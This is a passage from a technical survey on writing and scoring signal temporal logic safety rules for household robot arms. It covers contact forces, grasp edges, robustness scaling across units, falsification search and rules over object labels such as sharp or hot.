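Dhonthi and colleagues acknowledge that the force clause already holds before the robot reaches the holder, because it uses "eventually" and the arm touches nothing at the start. Under the standard definition, the score for "eventually" depends only on the best moment, so it would stay the same however hard the shaft hit the holder later. The optimiser still reduced the insertion force because the researchers used a different robustness measure that takes other moments into account. Using "always" during the insertion would have expressed the aim directly and allowed a monitor to detect a hard insertion with the formula.

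Joint torque is another possible signal. Fan and colleagues limit it to 87 N·m. An example from Mensah and Kress-Gazit limits torque commands over the last second to 12 N·m at the two wrist joints and 80 N·m at all joints. An arm needs torque to hold itself up, so this signal isn't constantly zero before contact. But it combines the effects of gravity, acceleration and contact, so a high value may mean only that the robot is lifting a heavy pan.

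Other studies leave contact out of the formula. In *Cooperative Object Manipulation under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks and Uncertain Dynamics* (Sewlia, Verginis and Dimarogonas), two arms move an object together. The formulas concern only the object's position and orientation, the method assumes a rigid grasp, and the arms need no force sensors. The arms could satisfy such a formula while squeezing the object hard enough to damage it. In *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2023), a drone brings tools to workers on power lines. The STL formula governs the flight to each worker, including the direction of approach, and a separate controller handles the physical handover.

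### Grasp, release and slip as edges

Many contact rules concern the moment at which contact begins or ends. Such a change is called an edge. With "held" for "the gripper holds the object", LTLf expresses the two edges like this:

- Grasp, a rising edge: ¬held ∧ X held
- End of the grasp, a falling edge: held ∧ X ¬held

A falling edge alone doesn't distinguish putting a mug down from dropping it. In SafeManip, Huang and colleagues count the end of a grasp as a release only if the gripper is opening or something already supports the object. They require every end of a grasp to be a release, with an exception for flickering contact readings. If a mug slides out of a gripper that is still closing, the grasp ends without a release, and the monitor reports a violation.

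An object can slip while still touching the gripper, so detecting slip requires a signal for the object's motion relative to the gripper. SafeManip reports a slip if the object shifts by 3 cm or turns by 0.3 radians (about 17°) relative to the gripper from one frame to the next. The frames are 0.05 seconds apart, so 3 cm per frame is a speed of 0.6 m/s. A bottle that slides down through the gripper at 0.1 m/s moves only 5 mm per frame, so this check doesn't detect it. Fan and colleagues instead treat 2 cm of downward motion during gripper contact as a slip. If that motion is measured from the start of the grasp, the bottle would reach the limit after sliding for 0.2 seconds.

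STL can also limit the time between approach and contact. In *Video2STL* (2026), a vision-language model proposes formulas for teaching robots from demonstrations, including this one for pushing a cube:

F[0, H] (near(gripper, cube) ∧ F[0, h] engaged(gripper, cube))

The formula requires the gripper to be near the cube at some point before time H and then to engage it within a further time h. It is written in parametric STL, where constants such as H and h start as unknowns and the method fills them in from expert runs. It requires one successful approach but allows the robot to knock the cube about beforehand.

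Edges are less useful as scores because their margins depend on the sampling rate. Suppose "held" means a grip force of at least 5 N, and the force rises from 0 to 12 N in one step. The "and" in the rising edge takes the smaller of the two margins, 5 − 0 and 12 − 5, so the edge scores 5 N. If the monitor samples ten times as often, the force rises by 1.2 N per step and crosses the threshold between samples of 4.8 and 6.0 N, so the same grasp scores only 0.2 N. For a rule of the form "if this edge occurs, then ψ", the edge's margin also caps the size of any violation, so faster sampling can make a serious failure look marginal. It is safer to detect the edge as a true-or-false event and score only what must follow it.

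### How simulators distort peak force

At each internal time step, a simulator's solver computes the contact forces needed to keep objects from passing through one another. The peak force therefore depends on the solver's settings as well as on the collision. For example, stopping a 2 kg object that hits a shelf at 0.2 m/s takes an impulse of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 N·s. If the solver stops the object within one 2-millisecond step, the average force is 200 N. If it spreads the stop over 20 milliseconds, the average is 20 N. The same collision can therefore far exceed a 40 N limit or stay well below it, depending on the solver's settings.

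Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their results. MuJoCo, the physics simulator they use, resolves contact once per step, which smooths out brief, high force peaks and makes their size partly an artefact of the simulation. Robustness is calculated from these peaks, so under a 200 N limit, the difference in score between contacts of 201 N and 500 N is only as reliable as the simulated peaks.

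Slow sampling can also miss an impact completely. A monitor that reads the force 20 times a second takes a reading every 50 milliseconds. In the spring model used for the approach speed, with a mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the object stays in contact with the surface for only about 31 milliseconds, so the whole collision can fall between two readings. Recording the highest force over all internal steps since the last reading prevents this, but it also preserves any false spikes.

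One way to filter out false spikes is to ignore any force that exceeds the limit for only one control step. In LIBERO, this would clear at least half of the runs that broke a force limit, including any in which the robot really delivered a short, hard blow. Impulse is more stable than peak force, because stopping the 2 kg object takes 0.4 N·s however the solver spreads the force over time. In falsification, an optimiser that minimises the score will tend to find conditions in which the solver produces the largest spikes. Before reporting such a violation, a tester should rerun it with a shorter internal step and check that the verdict holds.

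### A contact rule without a force limit

SafeManip avoids the problem of unreliable peaks by not using force. Huang and colleagues take the simulator's list of touching pairs and keep those in which the robot, or an object it is holding, touches something else. They remove the contacts that the task permits, such as the robot touching the object it has to move or the handle it has to pull. Any other contact is forbidden, but the monitor reports a violation only at the 21st consecutive 50-millisecond frame of forbidden contact, after about one second.

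This rule flags a robot that leans its elbow on a cabinet, drags a held pan along a wall or keeps pushing against a shelf it has not detected, even when the force is too small to violate a 140 N limit. It misses contact that ends within a second, such as a hard blow that knocks over a vase, a series of such blows with gaps between them, or a knife held against someone's arm for half a second.

The rule also does not cover excessive force in permitted contacts. The stove button is part of the task, so SafeManip's definition would permit every press that exceeded 140 N in the SPECOLA test, however long it lasted. It would also permit a robot to crush the egg it is supposed to pick up.

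The researchers chose the 20-frame tolerance to excuse brief grazes. They checked the monitor against 100 verdicts on recorded human demonstrations, all confirmed by a human reviewer. The monitor agreed with every verdict at tolerances of up to 20 frames, but with only 75% at 40 frames. However, the monitor had already reported 81 of the 100 cases as violations and passed only 19. The check is therefore good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms, but weak evidence that contacts shorter than a second are harmless. Adding a peak-force limit that also covers permitted contacts would catch many of the blows and crushed eggs, but the verdict would again depend on the simulator's contact solver.

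## Combining distances, forces and angles in one robustness value

The complete knife rule joins a clearance, an angle and a force with "and", so its standard robustness is the minimum of margins in metres, degrees and newtons. Suppose that at the worst moment of a run the knife is 0.35 m from the person, the blade points 72° away and the contact force is 34 N. The margins are then 0.05 m, 12° and 6 N, so the clearance alone sets the score at 0.05. The force could rise to 39.95 N, only 0.05 N below its limit, without changing the score.

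If an engineer records the same distance in millimetres, the margins become 50, 12 and 6, and the force sets the score. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019). Their example is a car rule in which engine speed produces margins in the thousands and road speed margins in the tens. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) that a score built from different units has no direct physical meaning. Most testers still face this problem because, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the minimum and maximum remain the most common choice in testing and monitoring.

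### Why rescaling never changes the verdict

The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by a positive number before taking the minimum. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.05/0.30 ≈ 0.17 for clearance, 12/60 = 0.20 for the angle and 6/40 = 0.15 for the force. The force now sets the score, which would fall to 0.025 if the force rose to 39 N.

This cannot turn a violation into a pass or a pass into a violation. For a recording with a finite number of steps, the proof works outwards from the predicates:

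1. Dividing a margin by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of both the original score and the rescaled one, so they still agree.
3. A minimum is negative if at least one of its inputs is negative, positive if all of them are positive, and zero otherwise. Its sign therefore depends only on the signs of the inputs. The same is true of a maximum.
4. "And", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" use only minimums and maximums, so every larger part of the formula also keeps its sign.

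Each predicate can have its own divisor, but dividing changes how runs rank. Suppose the readings in a second run are 0.40 m, 72° and 39 N. Its raw score is 0.10, which looks safer than the first run's 0.05. After division by the limits, the second run scores 0.025 and the first 0.15, so a search for violations would continue from the second. Both scores define the same set of violations, but a search that has to stop after a few hundred simulations may find a violation using one score and miss it using the other.

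### What to divide by

A designer can divide by the limit, by the range of values the signal normally takes, or by a tolerance, the smallest difference that matters in practice. With invented ranges and tolerances, each choice makes a different clause of the knife rule set the score:

| Divisor | Clearance | Angle | Force | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit (0.30 m, 60°, 40 N) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 | force |
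| Range (1.5 m, 180°, 100 N) | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.060 | clearance |
| Tolerance (0.02 m, 5°, 2 N) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | angle |

Dividing each margin by its limit needs no extra numbers, but it fails when the limit is zero, and the result depends on how the designer words the rule. For example, "at least 60° away from the person" means the same as "at most 120° from the direction directly away from the person". Under the second wording, the blade at 72° from the person is measured as 108° from the opposite direction, so its margin is 12/120 = 0.10 instead of 12/60 = 0.20. The angle's margin would then become the lowest of the three.

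Chalupa and colleagues suggest scaling by known operating bounds. Each signal needs its own range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) illustrates this with a rule about a car's road speed and engine speed. The road speed's margin is 45, which is far from a violation, but dividing it by 2,100, a figure that comes from the engine speed's range, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near miss. For robot arms, the range itself can be hard to determine. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) notes that the boundaries of the arm's workspace are difficult to obtain.

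Tolerances take more work to choose, but they make the score meaningful again. A score of 2.4 means that the rule would still hold if every reading were off by less than 2.4 tolerances, which is 0.048 m, 12° and 4.8 N. The raw score of 0.05 guarantees only that the rule holds for errors below 0.05 m, 0.05° and 0.05 N.

Weighting a margin by 2 is the same as dividing it by 0.5. Weights can have the opposite effect to what the designer intends. If the designer doubles the force margin because force matters most, a violation of −0.15 counts as −0.30. But a positive margin of 0.15 also becomes 0.30, so a search that minimises the score will target the other clauses first. To direct the search towards force, the designer has to make positive force margins smaller.

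Another common step is to squash every margin into the range from −1 to 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) does this with the function tanh, to make a learning method less sensitive to extreme values. Squashing doesn't replace scaling, because tanh keeps the sign and order of the margins. The same clause still sets the minimum, and runs rank in the same order. In the raw knife example, clearance still scores 0.05, while 6 N and 12° both become almost exactly 1.

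### Letting several clauses contribute

Even with well-chosen divisors, the minimum depends on one clause at one moment. An ordinary average would let the other clauses contribute, but it can be positive even when a clause is violated. For example, margins of 0.17, 0.20 and −0.025 average to about +0.11, although the run breaks the force limit. The definitions below let the other clauses contribute and avoid this problem in different ways. In each, r₁ to r_m are the scaled margins joined by "and".

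**Arithmetic-geometric mean.** Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, use one formula for satisfied rules and another for violated ones:

- if all margins are positive: ((1 + r₁) × … × (1 + r_m))^(1/m) − 1
- otherwise: the sum of the margins that are negative, divided by m

They apply matching formulas to "or" and to the temporal operators, and require every signal to lie between −1 and 1. They prove that a positive score means the rule holds and a negative one means it doesn't. An earlier proposal in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* averages only over time. It still takes the minimum when "and" joins a distance in metres and a force in newtons, so it doesn't address mixed units.

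**Additive semantics.** Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, a study from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, store the true-or-false verdict separately from a size that is never negative. The verdict is therefore always exact. If all clauses hold, the size is:

1 / (1/r₁ + … + 1/r_m)

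This is the formula for electrical resistors in parallel, in which the smallest value has the most influence. If some clauses fail, the size is the sum of their shortfalls.

**A weighted average centred on the minimum.** Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, give most weight to the lowest margin, r_min. If all margins are positive, the score is the average of the margins with these weights:

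wᵢ = exp(−ν (rᵢ − r_min) / r_min)

A larger ν brings the score closer to the minimum. If r_min is negative, a similar formula first replaces every margin with a negative number no lower than r_min, so that positive margins can't cancel a violation. The score always has the same sign as r_min.

**Smooth minimum.** This is the formula with temperature τ from the discussion of spatial logic, whose sign isn't exact.

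With the limit-scaled knife margins, and only the force changing, the scores are:

| Definition | 34 N | 39 N | 41 N (violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.150 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.172 | 0.128 | −0.008 |
| Additive | 0.057 | 0.020 | false, size 0.025 |
| Weighted average, ν = 3 | 0.165 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Smooth minimum, τ = 0.02 | 0.142 | 0.025 | −0.025 |

The arithmetic-geometric mean hardly falls as the force approaches its limit. It is still about 0.12 at 39.99 N, then drops to zero at 40 N. The value therefore gives a falsification search little indication that a violation is close. The table of properties in the Bosch study lists this measure as continuous, but the calculation shows a jump, and Varnai and Dimarogonas also describe it as discontinuous.

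They prove that some such defect is unavoidable, because no score for "and" can have an exact sign, be smooth, and stay the same when a designer states one clause twice. Consider two clauses with margins a and b. If a is 0 and b is positive, the run is exactly on the boundary, so the score must be 0 however large b is. The score's slope in the direction of b is therefore 0 where both margins are 0, and by the same argument, so is its slope in the direction of a. If the score is smooth, raising both margins to a tiny value ε must then leave it at 0, to a first approximation. But two identical clauses with margin ε should score ε, which is a contradiction. The minimum and the weighted average are smooth except where clauses tie for the lowest margin. Additive semantics lacks the third property, because stating a satisfied clause twice halves its score.

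None of these definitions removes the need for scaling. With the raw margins of 0.05, 12 and 6, the weighted average is 0.05, the same as the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas call their measure scale-invariant, but this means multiplying all margins by the same factor, not changing the unit of one signal. Additive semantics gives 0.049 at 34 N and 0.047 at 39 N, so the force has a visible effect only in the last newton before its limit. The smooth minimum is worse. At τ = 0.1, the angle and the force have no effect, and at τ = 5, which is large enough for them to matter, a run that keeps the rule scores −1.6.

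A cautious version of smoothing also replaces each maximum with a formula that never exceeds it, such as an average weighted towards the largest value. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) lists such under-approximations among the current options. With these formulas, a positive score proves that the run satisfies the rule if "not" applies only to predicates, but a negative score doesn't prove a violation. Cautious smoothing therefore suits planning better than falsification.

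### How the definitions compare in experiments

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three definitions of robustness on a simulated point robot that had to keep visiting two circular regions. A learning algorithm adjusted the robot's motion, and they ran each setting 25 times. With no initial guidance, the minimum led to a feasible solution in 84% of runs, their weighted average in 60% and the arithmetic-geometric mean in 48%. With weak guidance, the figures were 100%, 100% and 28%. Among successful runs, those using the weighted average satisfied the task 20 to 25% sooner than those using the minimum.

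The 2021 study by Dhonthi and colleagues used a simulated seven-joint Panda arm. The gripper had to visit three regions, the first between 3 and 4 seconds, the second between 8 and 10, and the third between 13 and 15. An optimiser adjusted nine parameters, covering the duration and end position of each movement. The planned budget was 60 evaluations per experiment, each taking about 25 minutes. With Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score from earlier trials, the share of evaluations that satisfied the whole formula was:

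- 29.9% with a smooth measure designed to keep positive scores trustworthy
- 27.4% with Varnai and Dimarogonas's weighted average
- 20.0% with the arithmetic-geometric mean
- 12.7% with the standard minimum
- 10.0% with the ordinary smooth minimum and maximum
- 9.9% with a measure that combines space and time margins

With CMA-ES, an optimiser that evolves a population of candidates, no measure exceeded 6.7%, or about four evaluations in 60, compared with one for the minimum. The paper reports no repeated experiments, so these differences could easily be chance. The gap between 12.7% and almost 30% is more suggestive. Every clause in this task concerned position, so the study provides some evidence for smoother measures in reaching tasks but none about combining metres with newtons. It also optimised the arm to satisfy a formula, whereas a falsifier searches for behaviour that violates one.

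The Chalmers study tested falsification directly, though not on robots. It compared the minimum and additive semantics with a constant score of +100 for a kept rule and −100 for a broken one, which gives an optimiser no more guidance than random testing. For each setting, the researchers ran simulated annealing 20 times, with at most 1,000 simulations per attempt. These are some of the numbers of attempts that found a violation:

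| Rule | Minimum | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: gears in five time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Car: engine speed below 3,500 in fourth gear at part throttle | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Car: stay in a new gear for 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Signal converter, input within ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal converter, input within ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Artificial switching system, threshold 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

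No definition performed best overall, and for the signal converter, changing only the allowed input reversed the ranking. The switching system was deliberately designed so that the score rises on the way to the violation, which means an optimiser that follows the score moves away from the violation. Of the rules in the table, only the one about fourth gear combines different physical quantities, and additive semantics had a large advantage on it. For another mixed rule, on road speed and engine speed, additive semantics found violations in 12 attempts and the minimum found them in 9. Two rules on one car model are too few to establish which definition works best for kitchen tasks, but the constant score is worth including as a baseline in any test of a household rule.

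Lidén Eddeland and colleagues also explain why additive semantics can mislead. Additive semantics combines all moments of a run, so unlike the minimum, it can distinguish a run with two near misses from a run with one. But if a run is very safe for a long time and then comes very close to a violation, the long safe stretch can give it a higher score than a run with a milder near miss.

### Searching one clause at a time

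The knife rule is broken if any of its three clauses is broken. A tester can therefore run a separate search for each clause, minimising its robustness in metres, degrees or newtons, without comparing units. The verdict is still exact, but each search gets only a third of the simulations.

Zhang and colleagues divide the simulations adaptively. They treat each clause as a slot machine with an unknown payout, a setting known as the multi-armed bandit problem. Before each attempt, the program chooses the clause j with the highest value of:

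R_j + c √(2 ln(k − 1) / N_j)

R_j is the clause's average reward so far, N_j is the number of attempts spent on it, k is the number of the current attempt, and c is a constant. The second term grows for neglected clauses, so the program returns to them now and then. The reward is the share of the clause's margin that the search has removed:

(highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far

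Both numbers in this fraction have the same unit, so the reward is unitless. Suppose the search has reduced the clearance margin from 0.20 m to 0.15 m and the force margin from 20 N to 6 N. The rewards are 0.25 and 0.70, so the program will tend to continue with the force margin.

To test sensitivity to units, the researchers multiplied one signal and its limit by various factors. One rule required a car's speed and engine speed to stay below their limits, and they made 30 attempts to falsify each of five versions of it. Breach, a standard falsification tool that uses the minimum, succeeded in an average of 29.6 of the 30 attempts when speed was multiplied by 0.01, 11.2 at a factor of 1, 0.4 at 10 and 0.2 at 1,000. The bandit method averaged 29.4, 28.0, 27.6 and 28.0 successes at the same factors.

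The factor of 10 made the two signals similar in size, which a designer would normally aim for, yet it almost eliminated Breach's successes. The search focused on the engine-speed limit, which the car could not exceed. The factor of 0.01 worked because it made the speed margin tiny, so the search focused on the clause that could be broken. Good scaling for a search therefore depends on what the system can do, which a designer may not know in advance.

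The method handles only two clauses joined by one "and" or "or", so it would need an extension for the knife rule. Force clauses are also difficult. Their margin is flat before contact, so their reward stays at zero and the program will rarely choose them. Adding the distance before contact to the force signal, as in the handle example, would give these clauses a nonzero reward before contact.

Separate searches aren't enough for a rule with "or", because both sides have to fail at the same moment to violate it. For example, the rule "whenever the person is within 0.5 m, the knife moves at no more than 0.25 m/s" is violated only if the person is close while the knife is fast. When Zhang and colleagues' program works on one side of such a rule, it scores that side only at moments when the other side has already failed. Here, it would measure the speed margin only while the person is within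 0.5 m.

In 2025, Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues extended the idea of separate targets in *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set*. They approximate the set of all signals that violate a formula as a collection of boxes, then search for each box separately or in parallel. They report speedups of 10 to 100 times over existing methods. However, the method works with one-dimensional signals, so it can't yet handle a rule that combines clearance and force.

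### The judgement hidden in a common scale

One objection to all common scales is that they rank harms implicitly. Dividing by the limits treats a clearance of 0.27 m and a force of 44 N as equally serious, because both violate their limits by 10%. But the first brings a blade closer to a person, while the second might only scratch a drawer. An engineer who chose the divisors to help an optimiser may never have compared these harms.

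The objection doesn't affect pass-or-fail verdicts, because the sign proof shows that every positive scale gives the same list of violations. Leaving out the scale isn't neutral, since the raw minimum treats 1 m, 1° and 1 N as equal, which is hard to defend as a judgement about harm.

The objection is stronger when the size of the score matters. If a tester ranks violations by score, the scale determines which ones engineers fix first. If the score is a reward for training a robot, an average-based score lets the robot trade some clearance for a gentler grip, at a rate set by the divisors. Even when the score only guides a search for violations, the scale affects which ones the tester finds before the budget runs out.

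A tester can avoid part of the problem by using the combined score only inside the search and reporting each clause's margin in its own unit. A report such as "Clearance 0.03 m too small, force 6 N below its limit" leaves the comparison to the reader. If the program has to compare runs, a lexicographic order ranks the rules by importance and considers a lower rule only when the higher ones tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this to planning. The ranking makes the judgement about importance visible, but the judgement is extreme, because if clearance ranks above force, a 1 mm shortfall in clearance outweighs any amount of excess force.

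A Pareto comparison assumes less, ranking one run below another only if the first is worse on at least one clause and better on none. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) uses Pareto optimality for rules that can't all be satisfied at once. Many pairs of runs can't be ranked this way, such as one with the knife at 0.27 m and a force of 30 N and another with the knife at 0.35 m and a force of 44 N. Ranking those two requires evidence about injuries and damage, which the formula doesn't contain.

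## Rules about kinds of objects and vague norms such as careful handling

To cover scissors and skewers as well as the knife, a designer can write one rule for every sharp object: whenever the robot holds something sharp, it keeps that object at least 0.30 m from the person. With ∀ for "for all" and o for an object, the formula is:

G ∀o (sharp(o) ∧ held(o) → d(o) ≥ 0.30 m)

Without "held", the robot would break the rule whenever the person stood next to a pair of scissors that it had never touched.

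### "For all" as a minimum

If the designer has a complete list of the objects in the kitchen, "for all" is shorthand for a long "and" with one copy of the rule per object, so the rule's robustness is the lowest score among the copies. Suppose the robot carries a tray with a knife, scissors and a skewer, and the rule counts all three as held. At the worst moment they are 0.34, 0.41 and 0.26 m from the person. If the required distance is 0.30 m, the margins are 0.04, 0.11 and −0.04 m, and the robustness is −0.04 m. That number doesn't identify the skewer, so a monitor should report the object along with the score. If nothing in the kitchen is sharp, there are no scores to compare, and the robustness is plus infinity by convention. A tester should record that the rule never applied and not count the run as evidence of safety.

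Some robot controllers use the same minimum without temporal logic. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an instruction such as "avoid the vase" selects the obstacles. The score is the smallest distance from any selected obstacle to the arm or anything it is holding, minus a threshold. The held object matters because a gripper can clear a vase by 20 cm while the pan it carries knocks the vase over.

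"There exists", written ∃, takes the maximum instead. Chalupa and colleagues use this idea to score signal first-order logic, whose quantifiers range over times and numbers, not objects. A designer can then require that a mug comes to rest at some height after the robot lets go, without specifying the height. Suppose the mug must stay within 5 mm of one level for two seconds, and its height varies by 4 mm during the steadiest two seconds of the run. The best level is halfway between the highest and lowest points, at most 2 mm from the mug's height, so the score is 5 − 2 = 3 mm.

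A rule about two objects, such as "never hold a container of liquid above an electrical device", needs a copy for every ordered pair of objects. With 30 objects, that is 30 × 29 = 870 copies, and a rule about three objects would need 24,360. An 8-second recording with 20 steps per second has 161 steps, so a monitor of the two-object rule makes about 140,000 checks. That is easy for a computer, and false alarms are a bigger problem. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a run, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^870, or 58%. If the rule is restricted to the relevant kinds of objects, four containers and three devices make only 12 pairs, and the chance falls to 1.2%.

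### ManipVerse and its labels

Rules about sharp, fragile or raw objects need labels that identify which objects those are. Huang and colleagues built a database called ManipVerse to supply such labels to the rules in SafeManip. It contains 262 entities (220 categories of objects and 42 classes of fixtures), 60 properties and 1,569 associations between entities and properties, or about six per entity. Its structure follows WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each entity appears in four trees, which describe what it is, what hazards it poses, what one can do with it and what role it plays in a task. Meat, for example, comes under food in the first tree.

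The labels come in three layers. The first comes from the simulator's metadata, and the second from fixed common-sense rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw". For the third, the researchers added labels with the help of a language model and verified them against real settings.

A rule attached to a property applies to new objects because the formula doesn't refer to any particular object. If someone adds a potato peeler to the kitchen and labels it sharp, the clearance rule covers it, and nobody has to edit or recheck the formula. The trees reduce the work further because an object can inherit properties from the class above it. Objects also inherit errors, so labeling "cutlery" as sharp would make every spoon count as sharp.

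Missing labels are harder to notice than wrong ones. ManipVerse contains 10% of the 15,720 possible associations between 262 entities and 60 properties. Most of the rest must be correct omissions; milk, for example, is not a heating fixture. But a missing association looks the same whether someone rejected it or nobody considered it.

### Objects that appear or disappear

A person may open a drawer halfway through a run and reveal a knife that was not on the list. Whether the rule covers this knife depends on the order of the operators:

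- ∀o G (...) selects the objects at the start and then follows each of them.
- G ∀o (...) checks, at every step, the objects present at that step.

The order of "always" (G) and "for all objects" (∀o) makes no difference if the collection of objects is constant, as in an early logic for databases that *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) discusses. That paper's own logic instead lets "for all" range over whatever occurs at the current position in the trace. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) does the same in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a language for checking what a vehicle's cameras and other sensors have detected. If a new knife appears partway through an STPL trace, G ∀o covers it from its first frame, but ∀o G never covers it.

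A knife that disappears behind a pot causes a different problem. G ∀o skips the knife while it is out of sight. ∀o G still covers it, but in STPL any comparison involving a missing object is false. The monitor therefore reports a violation if the rule is written as "the distance is at least 0.30 m", but the run passes if the rule is written as "it is not the case that the distance is below 0.30 m". In STL, these two phrases mean the same thing. The designer has to decide what a hidden knife should count as and word the rule accordingly.

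Like LTLf, STPL gives only true-or-false verdicts. Checking formulas can also be very slow, although Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a fragment with an efficient algorithm. This fragment excludes formulas that select one object, select a second at a later moment, and then refer back to the first.

### Properties that change

A pan that is hot on the stove may be safe to touch an hour later, so a permanent "hot" label is wrong for part of the run. If the simulator models temperature, the rule can compare it with a limit. Otherwise, a monitor can count the pan as hot if it was on a lit burner within the last 20 minutes, for example. Metric first-order temporal logic suits such rules because its traces record which relations hold between objects at each time, so a formula can track the time for each pan separately. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*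 (2022) uses this logic for data protection. In one example, nobody may access a data item until 15 days after its collection, which has the same form as a rule against touching a pan until 20 minutes after it leaves the burner.

To exclude sheathed knives, the designer can replace sharp(o) with sharp(o) ∧ ¬sheathed(o), provided that the vocabulary has a predicate for sheathed objects. *SENTINEL* (2025), which has language models translate household safety requirements into temporal logic, allows ten object states in its prompt, including open, on, dirty and plugged in, but none that means hot or sheathed. A model could still write a rule about whether the stove is off, but that rule wouldn't cover a pan that stays hot after someone turns off the stove.

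SafeManip treats contamination as something that spreads. When an object touches raw food for more than about a second, the monitor records a contaminated spot on the object. The spot moves with the object and can contaminate the next thing that touches it, so contamination can pass from raw meat to a chopping board and then to a plate. Nothing removes the contamination, because the simulator has no cleaning skill. A robot that rinsed its contaminated gripper under the tap would still break the rule the next time it held a clean bowl.

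### Hazards that need two objects

Holding a cup of water above a laptop is risky, even though each object is harmless on its own. In *NEXUS*, a planning system for household robots, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) write a rule against pouring liquid onto electronics as G ¬pour(liquid, electronics). Each property in ManipVerse describes only one object, so Huang and colleagues combine properties inside the rule. One of their rules forbids any heating fixture from operating on any contents that are not cookable.

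Writing rules about properties instead of individual entities greatly reduces the number of rules that someone might have to consider. The 262 entities form 34,191 pairs, while the 60 properties form 1,770. However, the properties have to be specific enough to separate dangerous combinations from harmless ones. Bleach and an acidic limescale remover are both cleaning products, and mixing them releases chlorine gas. A rule against mixing any two cleaning products would also forbid harmless combinations, so the database would have to record which products contain bleach and which contain acid.

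### Wrong labels

A robot that identifies objects by camera may label a knife as a spoon, and the clearance rule then doesn't apply. Inconsistent labels can also be dangerous. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian, but the software did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path.

One rule applies to the labels themselves and requires that a new object receive a class within one second and keep that class until it disappears. In a driving recording, this rule flags a detector that labels someone a cyclist for two frames and a pedestrian in the third. It would not flag a detector that labels a knife as a spoon throughout.

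Another option is to use the detector's confidence. *PerceMon* (2021) explains that logics for perception data can refer to it. If the detector gives a probability for every class, the designer can apply the knife rule to any object with at least a 10% chance of being sharp. This catches more knives but raises more false alarms. A monitor can also treat an object as sharp for the rest of the run once the detector has labelled it so. This works for sharpness, which doesn't change during a short run, but not for heat, because the monitor would still treat a pan as hot after it had cooled.

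### A filter that turns caution into slowness

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses object labels to restrict how a robot moves. A safety filter changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep it within its limits. A language model uses the names of the held object and the objects in the scene to determine where the held object must not go, which objects call for caution, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. If the robot is holding a cup of water near a laptop, the cup must not go above the laptop, the laptop calls for caution, and the gripper may not rotate freely.

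The filter treats caution as a tighter limit on how fast the gripper can approach a forbidden region. Let h measure how far the gripper is from the region, with h = 0 at the boundary. In one demonstration, h could shrink at a rate of at most h² per second without caution and h²/4 with caution. Moving from h = 0.4 to h = 0.1 then takes at least 1/0.1 − 1/0.4 = 7.5 seconds without caution and 4 × 7.5 = 30 seconds with it.

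The researchers also had people steer the arm by remote control while it held a knife near balloons and a paper towel. On average, the arm violated a constraint in 49% of time steps without a filter, 31% with a filter that prevented only physical violations such as collisions, and 0% with the full filter. The 0% result shows that the filter enforces its list of constraints, but not that the list is right. In a separate test with over 50 reference constraints, the language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. Only the robot and what it held moved in the scenes, so the trials do not cover a person walking up to the knife.

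### Taking "handle knives carefully" apart

Brunke and colleagues' filter implements the example rule "be slower or more cautious when holding a knife" by slowing the robot's approach to forbidden regions. People usually expect careful handling to cover blade direction, clearance, grip and handover as well, and each of these needs its own signals and limits.

In a kitchen with two people, a blade can point away from one and towards the other, so a rule about blade direction needs a "for all" over people as well as objects. Checking only the blade's angle also misses the cutting edge, because a blade at 90° to a person passes even if the edge faces them.

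Speed should be measured at the knife's tip. If the tip is 0.25 m from the wrist and the wrist turns in place at 1 radian per second, the tip moves at 0.25 m/s. Clearance should be measured from the nearest point of the blade, because the centre of a 30 cm knife can be 15 cm further away than the tip. Choosing the limit requires measurements of people and robots.

For grip, the robot should hold the handle and not let go until something else supports the knife:

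G (released → supported)

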